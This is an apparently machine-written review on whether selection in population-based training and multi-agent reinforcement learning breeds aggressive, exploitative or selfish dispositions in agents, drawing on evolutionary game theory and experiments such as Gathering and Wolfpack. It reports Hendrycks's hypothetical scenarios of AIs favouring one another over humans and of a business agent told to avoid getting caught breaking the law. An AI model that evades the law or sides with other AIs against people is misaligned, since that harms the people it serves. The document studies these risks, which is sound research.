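# Dispositions produced by selection in population-based training and multi-agent reinforcement learning

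## Selection, learning and planning, and how to compare their results

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several artificial agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. In population-based training, engineers train many agents at once and periodically replace the weaker ones with altered copies of the stronger. Experiments of both kinds have produced agents that cooperate, attack one another, exploit a partner or commit themselves to a course of action. Such behaviour amounts to a disposition, or a tendency to act in a certain way, if it persists when partners or circumstances change. For example, an agent that fires on any agent near it, whether resources are plentiful or scarce, has a disposition to aggression, while one that fires only where this increases its reward may simply have learned when firing is rewarded.

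Comparing an aggressive agent with a competent planner in the same position can help in choosing a remedy. If the planner would also attack, the incentives cause the aggression, and changing them should change the agent's behaviour. If the planner would not attack, training has given the agent a disposition that the incentives do not explain and that may persist after they change.

### The hypothesis that competition selects for harmful dispositions

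In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argued that evolution by natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, and that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development because competition among companies and states erodes the safety measures that would otherwise shape the systems. For the second claim, he relied on the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some variants propagate faster than others. AI systems plausibly meet all three. In one of his examples, one business agent is ordered never to break the law and another is ordered not to get caught breaking it. The second has more options, so it will generally earn more, and other firms will copy it.

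In Hendrycks's argument, "selfish" covers any behaviour that increases the propagation of an agent's own information at others' expense, with or without intent. He says that a system that automates a task and leaves a person jobless often qualifies. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on his paper, defines selfish traits as those that expand AIs' influence at the expense of humans. Its examples include an AI that helps people build more intelligent but less interpretable successors, which an entirely obedient system could do. Experiments that measure which agents exploit others in a game therefore test only part of what the word covers.

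Hendrycks supports his argument with analogies (lions that kill rivals' cubs, cuckoos, the succession of web browsers) and scenarios that he labels hypothetical. Lewontin's conditions establish that selection will occur, but not which traits it will spread. Hendrycks therefore also has to argue that the mechanisms that sustain cooperation in nature will fail between humans and machines. He argues that reciprocity lasts only while humans have something to offer in return, and that kin selection, the spread of traits that help relatives, would make AIs partial to other AIs. He thus expects that AIs may well cooperate among themselves, so a laboratory result in which artificial agents cooperate with each other is not evidence against his argument.

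Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, propose a version that is easier to test. They think it plausible that evolution gave humans conflict-prone traits such as vengefulness, aggression, dishonesty and spite towards outsiders, and that competitive multi-agent training could do the same to machine-learning systems. This would be more likely, they argue, if developers select systems by their performance relative to other agents, or if the agents' objectives conflict outright, as when several must control one limited resource. They list as a largely unanswered question whether relative scoring makes agents more prone to conflict than absolute scoring.

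### Three routes to the same behaviour

Selection occurs when some variants in a population leave more copies than others because of how they performed. Fitness is the quantity that determines which variants leave copies. Selection can change a population's behaviour without any individual agent changing its own. For example, a population can go from peaceful to aggressive because its peaceful members disappeared.

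Reward learning happens inside one agent. Reward is the signal that the agent's learning algorithm works to increase, and it may differ from fitness. It may include intrinsic reward, which the agent generates internally, as well as reward from the environment. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard aim as a policy, a rule from situations to actions, that maximises the expected sum of discounted rewards. In Q-learning, a common method, the agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the long-run value of taking action a in state s. Each step yields a reward r and a new state s′, and the algorithm then moves the estimate slightly towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. This formula doesn't refer to other agents, so when several agents learn side by side, each experiences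 the others' learning as a change in its own environment.

A planner uses a model of the situation to work out what each available action would lead to, then takes the best one. This doesn't require copies or a history of rewards.

Selection, learning and planning can produce identical behaviour, but one way to tell them apart is to change the payoffs. A planner responds as soon as it knows about the change. A reward learner responds after enough new experience. An agent with a fixed rule installed by selection does not respond at all, though its population may over the following generations.

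Some authors use the term "selection" more broadly. Hammond and colleagues count gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights in whichever direction improves its score, as the most salient selection pressure on today's AI systems, although they also liken it to the development of a single organism. They do separate selection pressure from competitive pressure, which can exist where nothing adapts. The broad usage can mislead readers of experiments, because many results in multi-agent learning involve no selection among agents. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) trained pairs of agents in two small video games, Gathering and Wolfpack, and wrote of a rate of attack that "evolved" over 40 million steps. But no agent replaced another or inherited anything from it. Each had its own network and its own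 reward, and treated the other as part of the environment. Such agents are called naive learners, meaning that they improve their own payoff step by step and ignore how their behaviour affects the way others learn. Any aggression they show is evidence about reward learning, and supports a claim about evolution only by analogy.

### How population-based training works

Population-based training combines selection with reward learning. *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues, 2017), a paper from the AI company DeepMind, introduced it as a way to tune hyperparameters, the settings that govern how a network learns, such as the size of each weight update. The paper's reinforcement-learning experiments used populations of 10 to 80 and repeated the following cycle.

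1. Train. Each agent learns by gradient descent under its own settings.
2. Score. The program averages the agent's reward over its last ten episodes.
3. Copy. Once an agent has trained for between one and ten million steps since its last turn, the program ranks the population. An agent in the bottom 20% gives up its weights and settings and takes those of an agent drawn at random from the top 20%.
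4. Perturb. The program multiplies each copied setting by 1.2 or 0.8, at random, and training resumes.

The score used in the second step need not be the quantity that gradient descent improves in the first, though Jaderberg and colleagues say that the two should correlate. In their translation experiment, they trained the networks by gradient descent as usual but chose which ones to copy by BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality that gradient descent usually cannot optimise directly. An engineer can separate reward from fitness in the same way in a multi-agent experiment, by rewarding each agent for its own income and copying the agents whose team wins.

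Unlike in biological inheritance, the copy also receives what the donor learned during training, because the donor's trained weights are copied directly. Selection can also act on the reward. In the runs on Atari video games, one of the settings under selection was the weight on an intrinsic reward.

On fifteen levels of DeepMind Lab, a set of three-dimensional tasks, the best agent averaged 106% of human performance with population-based training and 93% with a random search using the same number of agents. Random search is a sensible comparison for engineering, but it is not enough for studying dispositions because it involves no copying. After many rounds of copying, most of a small population descends from a few ancestors, and any quirks those ancestors had will have spread, useful or not. Jaderberg and colleagues observe that agents that get lucky in exploring the environment quickly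 multiply. Attributing a disposition to selection therefore calls for a neutral control, a run with copying and variation in which scores don't affect which agents are copied.

### One game, worked through

In a social dilemma, all parties do better if all cooperate, but each gains by defecting or fears being exploited. The four payoffs are usually written as R, the reward for mutual cooperation; P, the punishment for mutual defection; T, the temptation to defect against a cooperator; and S, the sucker's payoff for cooperating with a defector. Leibo and colleagues call a game a social dilemma if R > P, R > S, 2R > T + S, and there is at least one motive to defect, either greed (T > R) or fear (P > S). In a sequential social dilemma, cooperation and defection are whole policies carried out over many steps, and the same inequalities apply to their long-run payoffs.

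The prisoner's dilemma contains both motives. With the values that Leibo and colleagues use for illustration, R = 3, S = 0, T = 4 and P = 1, it looks like this, with the row player's payoff first:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Defect | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

What a rational planner does in this game depends on what it can foresee and on what it can promise.

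A planner that maximises its one-shot payoff takes the other party's choice as given and picks the best single action. Defecting earns 4 instead of 3 if the other party cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other party defects, so two such planners both defect and earn 1 each.

A far-sighted maximiser takes into account how its present actions will change the other party's later behaviour. Suppose the game repeats without a known end, and each player cooperates until the other defects, then defects forever. Let d be the discount factor, the weight of a payoff one round ahead relative to the same payoff now. Steady cooperation is worth 3/(1 − d). Defecting today brings 4 now and 1 in every later round, for a total of 4 + d/(1 − d). Cooperation is at least as good when d ≥ (T − R)/(T − P), which here is 1/3. At d = 0.5, cooperation is worth 6 and defection 5. At d = 0.2, cooperation is worth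 3.75 and defection 4.25. Above the threshold, cooperation is possible but not guaranteed, because two players who expect each other to defect will both defect and confirm those expectations. Cooperation also depends on the threat of retaliation, since a far-sighted maximiser defects every round against a partner that always cooperates.

A committing maximiser can obtain cooperation in a single round by binding itself in advance to a policy that others observe. If it commits to doing whatever its partner does, the partner gets 3 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it cooperates. The maximiser can do better by committing to answer defection with defection, and cooperation with cooperation only 40% of the time. The partner still cooperates, because it expects 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, while the maximiser averages 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 4 = 3.6. This is an extortion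 strategy, which makes cooperation the partner's best reply and keeps the larger share of the gains. Since a maximiser can arrive at such a strategy by planning, exploitation is not by itself a sign that selection has distorted anything.

A population of simple agents now replaces the planners. Some always cooperate, the rest always defect, and payoff is fitness. The outcome depends on assortment (r), the degree to which agents meet their own type more often than they would by chance. With probability r an agent is paired with its own type, and otherwise with a random member of the population. If p is the share of cooperators, a cooperator meets another cooperator with probability r + (1 − r)p, and a defector meets one with probability (1 − r)p. Cooperators average 3r + 3(1 − r)p and defectors 1 + 3(1 − r)p. The difference is 3r − 1 for any p, so selection favours unconditional cooperators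 when r exceeds 1/3. With r = 0.5 and half the population cooperating, cooperators earn 2.25 and defectors 1.75.

In this matrix, an agent that cooperates loses 1 and gives its partner 3. Cooperation spreads when assortment exceeds 1/3, the ratio of the cooperator's loss to its partner's gain. Biologists call this Hamilton's rule, with relatedness in place of assortment. Hendrycks reverses the inequality, though his conclusion about humans and AIs fits the correct version. The far-sighted maximiser's threshold is also 1/3, but only because, with these payoffs, an agent gains the same amount by defecting whether its partner cooperates or defects.

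The designer of an experiment sets the relatedness r, knowingly or not. It is 1 when each agent is scored in games against its own copies, and close to 0 when partners are drawn at random from a large population, in which case selection favors defectors.

The choice of fitness matters at least as much. Suppose r is still 0.5 and half the population still cooperates, but each agent is scored by its margin over its partner instead of by its own payoff. A cooperator meets defectors in a quarter of its games and loses each of those by 4 points, so its average margin is −1. A defector's average is +1. Defectors now spread, although the agents and their encounters are the same as before, and they would spread at any assortment below 1. This is the first of the two circumstances that Hammond and colleagues named, and the hypothesis holds in this small model.

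### What would count as a divergence

The cooperators that prosper at r = 0.5 clearly behave in a way that none of the three maximisers would. A cooperator paired with a partner known to always defect still cooperates, and earns 0 every round. However, these cooperators prospered in a population with only two rules, and a rule that cooperated selectively might have displaced them.

Cooperation alone in that population would have been weaker evidence. Some decision theorists hold that a rational agent should treat its own choice as evidence about what a similar partner will choose. At r = 0.5, an agent that reasons this way expects 2.25 from cooperating and 1.75 from defecting, so it cooperates. These are the same figures that selection produces. The one-shot maximiser ignores that evidence by definition. A difference between its behaviour and that of the selected agents may therefore reflect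 a dispute about rationality as much as a fact about evolution.

Birch's review of *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018) reports the philosopher Samir Okasha's argument that many alleged cases of evolved irrationality disappear once one picks a suitable utility function, such as one that counts benefits to relatives, or describes the options more carefully. But an analyst who can choose the utility function after seeing the behaviour can make almost anything look rational. Comparing an artificial agent with a rational planner is therefore informative only if the planner's goal is set beforehand, as the fitness or reward that the experimenters actually used. The planner should also have the agent's information, time horizon and means of commitment. For example, it is a mistake to call an agent irrational for cooperating in a long repeated game when only a one-shot maximiser would defect.

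Some divergences remain whatever utility function is chosen. Birch describes one from the economist Arthur Robson. Lottery A yields 1 or 9 offspring with equal probability, and lottery B yields 1 or 8. Anyone who prefers more offspring to fewer takes A. But suppose one coin toss decides the outcome for all A-types together, as a harsh winter would, while each B-type gets its own toss. The B-types multiply by about 4.5 in each generation. The A-types multiply by 9 in a good generation and by 1 in a bad one, which comes to 3 per generation over the long run, so the B-types take over.

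The departure can also come from agents' beliefs rather than from how they choose. Kaznatcheev, Montrey and Shultz (2014), in *Evolving useful delusions*, simulated agents on a network where each had three neighbours, and let their beliefs about the game evolve. The agents acted selfishly and rationally on their beliefs, but false beliefs led them to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma where a planner who knew the true payoffs would have defected. In other models, evolution shapes the agents' preferences instead. A false belief and an altered preference may produce the same behaviour, but correct information about the payoffs should remove only the false belief.

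Lastly, a divergence is evidence about dispositions only if it persists. Du and colleagues list cooperation with partners never met in training among the main challenges of the field, because an agent must reciprocate with partners who are willing to cooperate and still resist exploitation by those who aren't. If an experiment reports only how agents behave towards their training partners, the divergence may be just a habit that suits those partners.

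## What models of evolving preferences predict

Economists have worked out when selection would replace a payoff-maximising agent with one that has other preferences. In their models, agents choose rationally by their own preferences within each encounter, and play settles at a Nash equilibrium, where no agent could better satisfy its preferences by changing only its own action. Across generations, the material payoff is fitness and determines which preferences spread. An agent that cares about its partner's income, or that likes to defect, acts on that preference, but the number of copies it leaves depends on its material payoff. Güth and Yaari introduced this design in 1992, and economists call it the indirect evolutionary approach.

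In these models, payoff maximisers compete with other types, so the results show directly when selection should produce something other than a planner whose goal is fitness.

### Chicken with visible and hidden types

In the game of Chicken, each player does best by holding firm (defecting) while the other gives way (cooperating), and both do worst if neither gives way. It is a social dilemma with greed but no fear, because a player facing a defector does better by cooperating than by defecting too.

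| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Defect | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

If two payoff maximisers have no way to settle which of them should yield, each cooperates half the time. Both actions then earn 2 on average, so neither player can gain by changing how often it cooperates.

The next case adds a type that prefers to defect whatever its partner does, with partners drawn at random from a large population. If types are visible, a maximiser that meets an always-defect agent cooperates, because cooperating gives it 1 and defecting gives it 0. The average payoffs to the row type are then as follows.

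| | Meets always-defect | Meets maximiser |
|---|---|---|
| Always-defect | 0 | 4 |
| Maximiser | 1 | 2 |

Let x be the share of always-defect agents. They earn 4(1 − x) on average, and maximisers earn x + 2(1 − x). When always-defect agents are rare, they earn almost 4 and maximisers earn about 2, so always-defect spreads. The averages are equal at x = 2/3. Above that share, always-defect agents meet each other too often and decline. Selection therefore lowers every agent's average payoff from 2, in a population of only maximisers, to 4/3, and raises the share of encounters in which both agents defect from 25% to 47%.

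If types are hidden, a maximiser knows only how common each type is. As always-defect agents enter, maximisers cooperate more often, so the population still cooperates half the time. Everyone earns 2, so always-defect has no advantage, and its share can drift anywhere up to one half. Above one half, the population cooperates less than half the time even if maximisers always cooperate, and always-defect agents earn less than maximisers. A single run that ended with 40% always-defect agents would therefore not show that selection had favoured them. A neutral control could show how much of that share chance alone produces.

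### Why observability matters

*Evolution of Preferences* (Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya, 2007) gives general results on how the observability of preferences affects which behaviour survives. In its model, agents are paired at random to play a symmetric game, any preference over the game's outcomes can arise, and each agent has a fixed probability of observing its partner's preferences. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (Wang and Wu, 2026) summarises the results as showing that only efficient outcomes can survive if agents always observe preferences, and that self-interested behaviour is robust if they never do. An outcome is efficient here if no other strategy would earn more when everyone used it.

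A preference affects its owner's action and, if the partner can see it, the partner's action too. When the preference is hidden, any departure from the best reply lowers the owner's fitness with no offsetting benefit.

In Chicken, the efficient outcome is full cooperation, which earns each player 3. The mixture with two thirds always-defect earns only 4/3, so it could not last once other types could arise. *Evolution of Preferences in Multiple Populations* (Tu and Juang, 2018) describes a "secret handshake" type that would upset it by playing the old way with incumbents and doing better with its own kind. Such an entrant could treat both existing types exactly as a maximiser does, but cooperate with its own kind and earn 3 where maximisers earn 2. An experiment with only a few variants may therefore produce an aggressive population that a richer set of variants would have displaced. Efficiency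 is necessary for stability but does not guarantee it.

Even rare observation can matter. In the prisoner's dilemma from the previous section, suppose an entrant cooperates only when it recognises another entrant. If the recognition is one-sided, the cooperating entrant loses 1 and its partner gains 3. Each entrant is in both positions equally often, so the type comes out ahead however seldom recognition occurs. *A note on “Evolution of Preferences”* (Pardo, 2017) shows that this depends on the quality of the signal. If the signal an agent receives about its partner's preferences is almost uninformative, every strict Nash equilibrium (one where any player who changes action alone does worse), including mutual defection, is stable again, no matter how often the signal arrives.

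When agents know each other's preferences, some departure from payoff maximisation should be normal. Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *What to maximize if you must*, found that in almost every game, and for almost every family of distortions of a player's payoffs, some degree of distortion is beneficial. The economist Larry Samuelson objected that such results assume preferences are visible, which itself needs explaining. Suppose that in Chicken a mimic looks like an always-defect agent but gives way when it meets one. It earns 4 against maximisers, as the real type does, and 1 against always-defect agents, where the real type earns 0. Mimics would spread, and looking like an always-defect agent would stop deterring anyone. An experimenter can rule out mimicry by giving each agent its partner's true type, but the result is then weak evidence about settings where agents can disguise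 themselves.

Salahshour and Couzin (2025), in *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas*, explicitly assume that agents know each other's preferences exactly. Each agent inherits a weight δ between 0 and 1 and values an outcome at (1 − δ) times its own payoff plus δ times its partner's. Agents meet once, play the Nash equilibrium of the game as they value it, and reproduce in proportion to their actual payoffs. An agent prefers to cooperate with a cooperator if its δ is above (T − R)/(T − S), and with a defector if its δ is above (P − S)/(T − S).

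An agent cooperates conditionally if its weight is above the threshold for answering cooperation with cooperation but below the threshold for tolerating defection. For example, with R = 4.5, S = 0, T = 5 and P = 1, the thresholds are 0.1 and 0.2. An agent with a weight of 0.15 values mutual cooperation at 4.5 and exploiting a cooperator at 4.25, so it cooperates with a partner that does the same. It values being exploited at 0.75 and mutual defection at 1, so it defects against a selfish partner. An agent that cares a little about others therefore receives cooperation that purely selfish agents don't. In the simulations, which set T at 5, cooperation evolved once R exceeded 4, even when the population mixed at random. Selfish maximisers did not keep the new types from spreading.

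The same formula gives less favourable results in Chicken, where no weight produces a conditional cooperator. With the payoffs above, an agent with a weight over 1/3 always cooperates, and an agent with a weight below 1/3 defects against it.

### Assortment when preferences are hidden

The previous section showed that unconditional cooperators can spread if agents of the same type meet often enough. Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, asked which preferences would spread under the same condition. They assumed that the population is large, that agents are paired at random with a fixed degree of assortment, and that agents cannot see each other's preferences but have correct beliefs about the population. They also assumed that the game is symmetric or that each agent is equally likely to take either role. They allowed almost any preference to compete.

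The winner has a definite form. Write π(x, y) for the payoff from playing x against y. The stable type maximises

(1 − κ) π(x, y) + κ π(x, x),

where κ, the degree of morality, equals the assortment. The first term is the agent's own payoff. The second is what it would earn if its partner acted as it does, which Alger and Weibull relate to Kant's rule of acting only as one could will everyone to act. To see why this type is stable, consider a rare mutant that plays y among residents who play x. With assortment r, it earns (1 − r) π(y, x) + r π(y, y) on average. Residents with κ = r have already chosen the action that maximises this quantity, so the mutant can at best equal them.

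In Chicken, the stable type cooperates with probability (1 + 4κ)/(2 + 2κ), up to a maximum of 1. It cooperates 50% of the time when assortment is zero, 80% at 0.25, and always from 0.5 upwards. But assortment does not always displace the payoff maximiser. In a prisoner's dilemma with R = 5, S = 2, T = 7 and P = 3, the stable type still defects when assortment is 1/4 or less, so a maximiser behaves identically and survives.

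A planner that treats its own choice as evidence about its partner's choice could follow the same formula, so here too assortment makes behaviour diverge only from that of the one-shot maximiser.

Alger and Weibull also show that when preferences are hidden, selection among fixed strategies and selection among preferences lead to the same behaviour. Changing the payoffs would again distinguish the two. Suppose assortment is 0.25 and the lone defector's payoff in Chicken rises from 4 to 5. Agents with evolved preferences should drop from 80% cooperation to 60% as soon as they know about the change and expect others to know too. Agents with a fixed rule should stay at 80% until selection changes the rule. Payoff maximisers should drop from 50% cooperation to 33%.

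This type of morality can benefit others less than selfishness does. Alger and Weibull give an example, suggested by Ariel Rubinstein, in which two players earn something only if they choose different actions. The one who takes the first action then earns 2, and the other earns 1. In a group whose members always take the first action, everyone earns nothing. A selfish visitor takes the second action, so the member they meet earns 2. A fully moral visitor chooses each action half the time, because that would be best if everyone did it, so the member they meet earns only 1 on average.

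Assortment arises whenever new traits spread among agents who also tend to meet one another. In one illustration, business students pick up new ethical views from a teacher and later form partnerships. If classes have 100 students, a new teaching influences 40 of them, and half of all partnerships are between classmates, assortment is about 0.2. Assortment also arises in a training population if copies of an agent occupy neighbouring positions and neighbours play together. When agents can see group membership but not preferences, the model predicts morality within the group and none towards outsiders. This resembles the partiality that Hendrycks expects AIs to show one another.

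### When agents choose their partners

In Wang and Wu's model, agents can leave one partner for another. A population has settled when no two agents would both rather be paired with each other than stay with their current partners. Partners can use a shared random signal, such as a coin toss, to decide who takes which role. Wang and Wu assume there is no penalty for switching partners, and they describe the settled state without modelling how the population reaches it.

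Partner choice reverses the first result for Chicken. With visible types, a maximiser earns 1 from an always-defect partner. Two maximisers can do better by following a random signal that assigns each agent a move. The signal picks mutual cooperation or either of the two outcomes in which only one agent yields, each with equal probability. Each maximiser then averages 8/3, and neither gains by ignoring its assigned move. Maximisers therefore choose each other, leaving always-defect agents to pair among themselves, earn 0 and die out. But maximisers don't win overall, because agents that care about the pair's total payoff can sustain full cooperation and earn 3 each.

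Caring only about the total is risky in other games. In one of Wang and Wu's examples, two selfish agents earn 3 each, while the best joint outcome gives one agent 8 and the other 2. An agent that cares only about the total will accept the 2 indefinitely. Two kinds of preference avoid both problems in every game when types are visible. Agents with the first kind insist on the best joint outcome and then look after their own share. Agents with the second, which Wang and Wu call parochial, value only encounters with their own type and maximise the joint payoff there. When types are hidden, only the parochial kind keeps its advantage in every game. An agent of the first kind may stay in a bad match because a new partner could be of another type and exploit it. That risk does not deter a parochial agent, which places no value on encounters with other types.

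### Predictions for experiments

If these models apply to artificial agents, an evolved population should behave differently from payoff maximisers only when agents can see each other's dispositions, are more likely to meet agents like themselves, or can choose their partners. An experimenter could test this by hiding the agents' types, pairing them at random and giving them no choice of partner. If a disposition other than payoff maximisation still evolved, it would need another explanation.

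Alger and Weibull note that assortment can be negative in a finite population because a lone mutant never meets its own type. In a population of ten without self-play, assortment is −1/9, and extending their formula for Chicken to that value gives 31% cooperation instead of 50%. Small training populations may therefore favour aggression even when types are hidden and partners are random.

Agents' beliefs could also lead selection to favour something other than maximising payoff. *Smart Transformations* (Galeazzi and Franke, 2015) simulated thousands of random two-action games among agents that had no definite belief about what their partner would do. Each agent therefore chose the action with the best worst case. Agents that judged outcomes by regret, the shortfall from the best reply, earned more than agents that judged them by payoff (6.63 against 6.46 with regret-minimising partners).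 This happened even though agents could not see each other's preferences, choose their partners or meet their own type more often than chance. But payoff maximisers that gave each of the partner's actions equal probability did as well as the regret minimisers, so the divergence came from how agents handled uncertainty about their partner's action.

When preferences are visible, the right comparison is a planner that can commit, because players with observable preferences can, as Tu and Juang put it, effectively make commitments. An always-defect agent wins concessions because its partner knows it will not back down, and a maximiser that can commit could get the same payoff of 4 by binding itself to defect. If two such planners decide simultaneously whether to bind themselves or stay free, their payoffs are those in the table of types above. In the symmetric equilibrium, each binds itself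 with probability 2/3, which is also the share of always-defect agents at which selection settled. Average behaviour therefore can't show whether a population contains evolved always-defect agents or planners making commitments.

One further encounter could distinguish a committing maximiser from an always-defect agent. If the maximiser learns, before it binds itself, that its partner is already bound to defect, it cooperates and earns 1, whereas an always-defect agent with the same information defects and earns 0.

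## Individual learners in resource and hunting games

The models of evolving preferences describe what happens when selection determines which agents remain. Leibo and colleagues at DeepMind introduced sequential social dilemmas in a 2017 study in which two agents learned from reward, without selection. Under some conditions the agents still came to attack each other often, so reward learning alone can produce conflict.

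### Gathering and Wolfpack

Both of the study's games take place on a grid, in episodes of 1,000 steps. An agent sees the squares up to 15 ahead of it and 10 to either side as coloured pixels. At each step it can move in one of four directions, turn left or right, fire a beam or stand still. Each agent uses Q-learning to train a neural network, called a deep Q-network, that estimates the value of each action from these pixels. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but it acts at random on every step at the start of training and on 10% of steps by the end. With eight actions to choose from, even an agent with no use for the beam would then fire it about once in 80 steps.

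Each agent also keeps a store of recent experiences, 100,000 by default, and trains on random samples from it. As old experiences drop out, the network adapts to changes in the other agent's behaviour, but only after they happen.

In Gathering, agents collect apples worth 1 each, and a collected apple reappears after a set delay. Agents can also fire a beam, and an agent hit twice leaves the game for a set time. The hit itself doesn't change either agent's reward. Leibo and colleagues varied both delays. After 40 million training steps, agents fired more often when apples were scarce or removals were long. These differences appeared early in training and mostly lasted. When further learning changed the firing rate, it almost always raised it.

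In Wolfpack, two agents play wolves chasing prey. When one touches the prey, every wolf within a certain radius receives a reward, which is larger if both are within it. Leibo and colleagues measured cooperation by the average number of wolves present at a capture. This number rose with the group bonus and the radius. Some wolves met first and then hunted together, while others found the prey alone and waited beside it for their partner.

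### Estimating the payoffs of whole policies

No single action in these games amounts to cooperation or defection, so Leibo and colleagues defined the dilemma over policies. They start from a behavioural measure, such as how often an agent fires while both agents are in play, and set two thresholds. Policies below the lower threshold form the cooperative set Π^C, and policies above the higher one form the defecting set Π^D. A policy between the thresholds belongs to neither. Let V(π, π′) be the expected discounted reward of an agent that follows π while its partner follows π′. For a cooperative policy C and a defecting policy D, the four payoffs are

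R = V(C, C), S = V(C, D), T = V(D, C), P = V(D, D).

The game and its two sets of policies form a sequential social dilemma if, from at least one starting state, these numbers satisfy the inequalities that define an ordinary social dilemma.

To estimate the payoffs in Gathering, Leibo and colleagues treated agents trained with plentiful apples and short removals as cooperators and agents trained with scarce apples and long removals as defectors. They drew agents from the two sets, had them play an episode against each other, and entered the rewards in the matching cell of a two-by-two table. They repeated this until the averages settled and did the same for each combination of delays.

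Not every combination produced a dilemma, but most of the dilemmas were prisoner's dilemmas. An agent is tempted to defect because it can remove its rival and take all the apples. It also has reason to fear cooperating, because a peaceful agent facing an attacker gets no time alone with the apples, whereas two attackers take turns removing each other and each get some. Wolfpack produced prisoner's dilemmas, games of Chicken and Stag Hunts. In a Stag Hunt, an agent has reason to fear cooperating but is not tempted to defect.

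Later researchers kept the method but obtained their cooperators differently. For *SocialJax*, a suite of nine such games, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained cooperators on a reward shared by all agents and defectors on individual rewards. *OpenSocialJax* (2026) used copies of a language model, GPT-6-Luna, and told some to care about the whole group and others only about themselves. The resulting tables describe the incentives that agents face, but not which policy an agent would learn from its own reward alone.

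### Patience

In both games, agents with a higher discount factor, which gives more weight to later rewards, defected more readily. Leibo and colleagues explain the Gathering result by noting that agents must spend time chasing and aiming before they gain a period without competition.

A planner would make the same calculation. Suppose an agent collects one apple per step while its rival is present and two while it is alone. An attack takes ten steps, during which the agent collects no apples, and then removes the rival for 25 steps. Over those 35 steps, at the study's default discount factor of 0.99, attacking yields a discounted total of 40.2 apples and sharing yields 29.7. At 0.9, attacking yields 6.5 and sharing 9.7, so an impatient planner would share. The patient planner would also share if a removal lasted only five steps (8.9 for attacking, 14.0 for sharing), or if apples were so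 plentiful that an agent collected them no faster alone. In the experiment, even patient agents did not learn to attack when apples were very abundant.

This explanation doesn't apply to Wolfpack, where patience reduced cooperation. A wolf that waits for its partner also gives up time now for a larger reward later, so patience might be expected to favour cooperation.

Research on simpler repeated games has mostly found that patience, meaning a higher discount factor, helps cooperation. In *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied Q-learners that remember the previous round of a repeated game in which cooperating costs c and gives the partner b. They proved that a strategy of cooperating after both players made the same move, and defecting otherwise, is stable if the discount factor exceeds c/(b − c), which is 1/4 for a cost of 1 and a benefit of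 5. In simulations, agents that began by always defecting learned this strategy. In *Evolution of cooperation with Q-learning* (2026), cooperation among learners that play with their neighbours was negligible at discount factors of 0.7 or below.

The two sets of findings are compatible, because patience strengthens whichever behaviour is rewarded later. In a repeated game with memory, that behaviour is cooperation, which leads the partner to cooperate in later rounds. In Gathering, it is attacking, which gives the attacker time alone with the apples. The networks in Gathering also received only the current view, so they could not respond to a rival's earlier actions unless the effects were still visible. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, argue that in two games of their own, agents that see only the current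 screen cannot maintain cooperation, because the screen does not show how the partner behaved earlier.

The 2017 study therefore does not show that far-sighted agents are more hostile in general. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) similarly concludes that, across the field, cooperation rates in repeated dilemmas depend at least as much on the discount factor and the kind of policy an agent can represent as on the learning algorithm.

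### Network size and the difficulty of learning

Leibo and colleagues also compared two sizes of neural network. Larger networks defected more than smaller ones in Gathering but less in Wolfpack. The estimated payoffs can't explain this reversal, since both games contain prisoner's dilemmas.

They attribute this to a difference in which behaviour is harder to learn in each game. In Gathering, an agent can collect apples while almost ignoring its rival, but attacking requires tracking and aiming at a moving target. In Wolfpack, an agent can hunt alone, but a joint capture requires coordinating with its partner. A larger network can learn the harder behaviour, which is attack in Gathering and cooperation in Wolfpack.

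A larger store of past experiences reduced defection in both games, and Leibo and colleagues explain this along the same lines. More experience with the other agent helps a wolf to coordinate. In Gathering, they suggest, it helps an agent to dodge more than it helps an agent to aim. (Geng and colleagues found that small batches help learners escape from mutual defection, but their "batch" is the number of samples in one update, so the results do not conflict.)

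The account fits the results, but Leibo and colleagues proposed it after seeing them and did not separately measure how hard each behavior is to learn. An experimenter could measure this by rewarding agents directly for hitting a rival or for joint captures, and recording how long networks of each size take to learn.

If the account is right, some of the peaceful behaviour in Gathering had little to do with restraint. A planner able to work out any policy would attack whenever attacking increased its reward. A small network that could not learn to aim would stay peaceful in the same conditions and get less reward as a result. In Wolfpack, the same limitation would make a small network hunt alone even when joint hunting brought more reward. Limited ability would explain both departures from rational planning without any special preference for peace or solitude.

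### A common resource and twelve agents

Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, put twelve deep Q-learners in a game where overharvesting destroys the supply of apples. The chance that an apple regrows in a given step depends on how many apples remain within two squares: 10% if there are more than four, 5% if there are three or four, 1% if there are one or two, and zero if there are none. Once agents strip a patch, it stays bare until the episode ends. Agents can also fire a beam, and a single hit removes the target for 25 steps, with no reward or penalty for either agent.

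An agent alone on a small map learned to harvest sustainably. Twelve agents together went through three phases. For about 900 episodes they wandered and collected what they found, and they learned not to tag one another because tagging brought them nothing. They then became so efficient at harvesting that they exhausted the apples in every episode. At the lowest point they collected less than half as much as when they had acted at random. From about episode 1,500 they began to tag one another, at first only when apples were very scarce and gradually when they were more plentiful too. The total harvest recovered and slightly exceeded its original level.

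The harvest recovered because agents removed by the beam could not collect apples. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, the agents learned much less sustainable behaviour. *Gossip Agents* (2026) attributes the sustainability in this earlier work to the exclusion of competitors rather than voluntary restraint.

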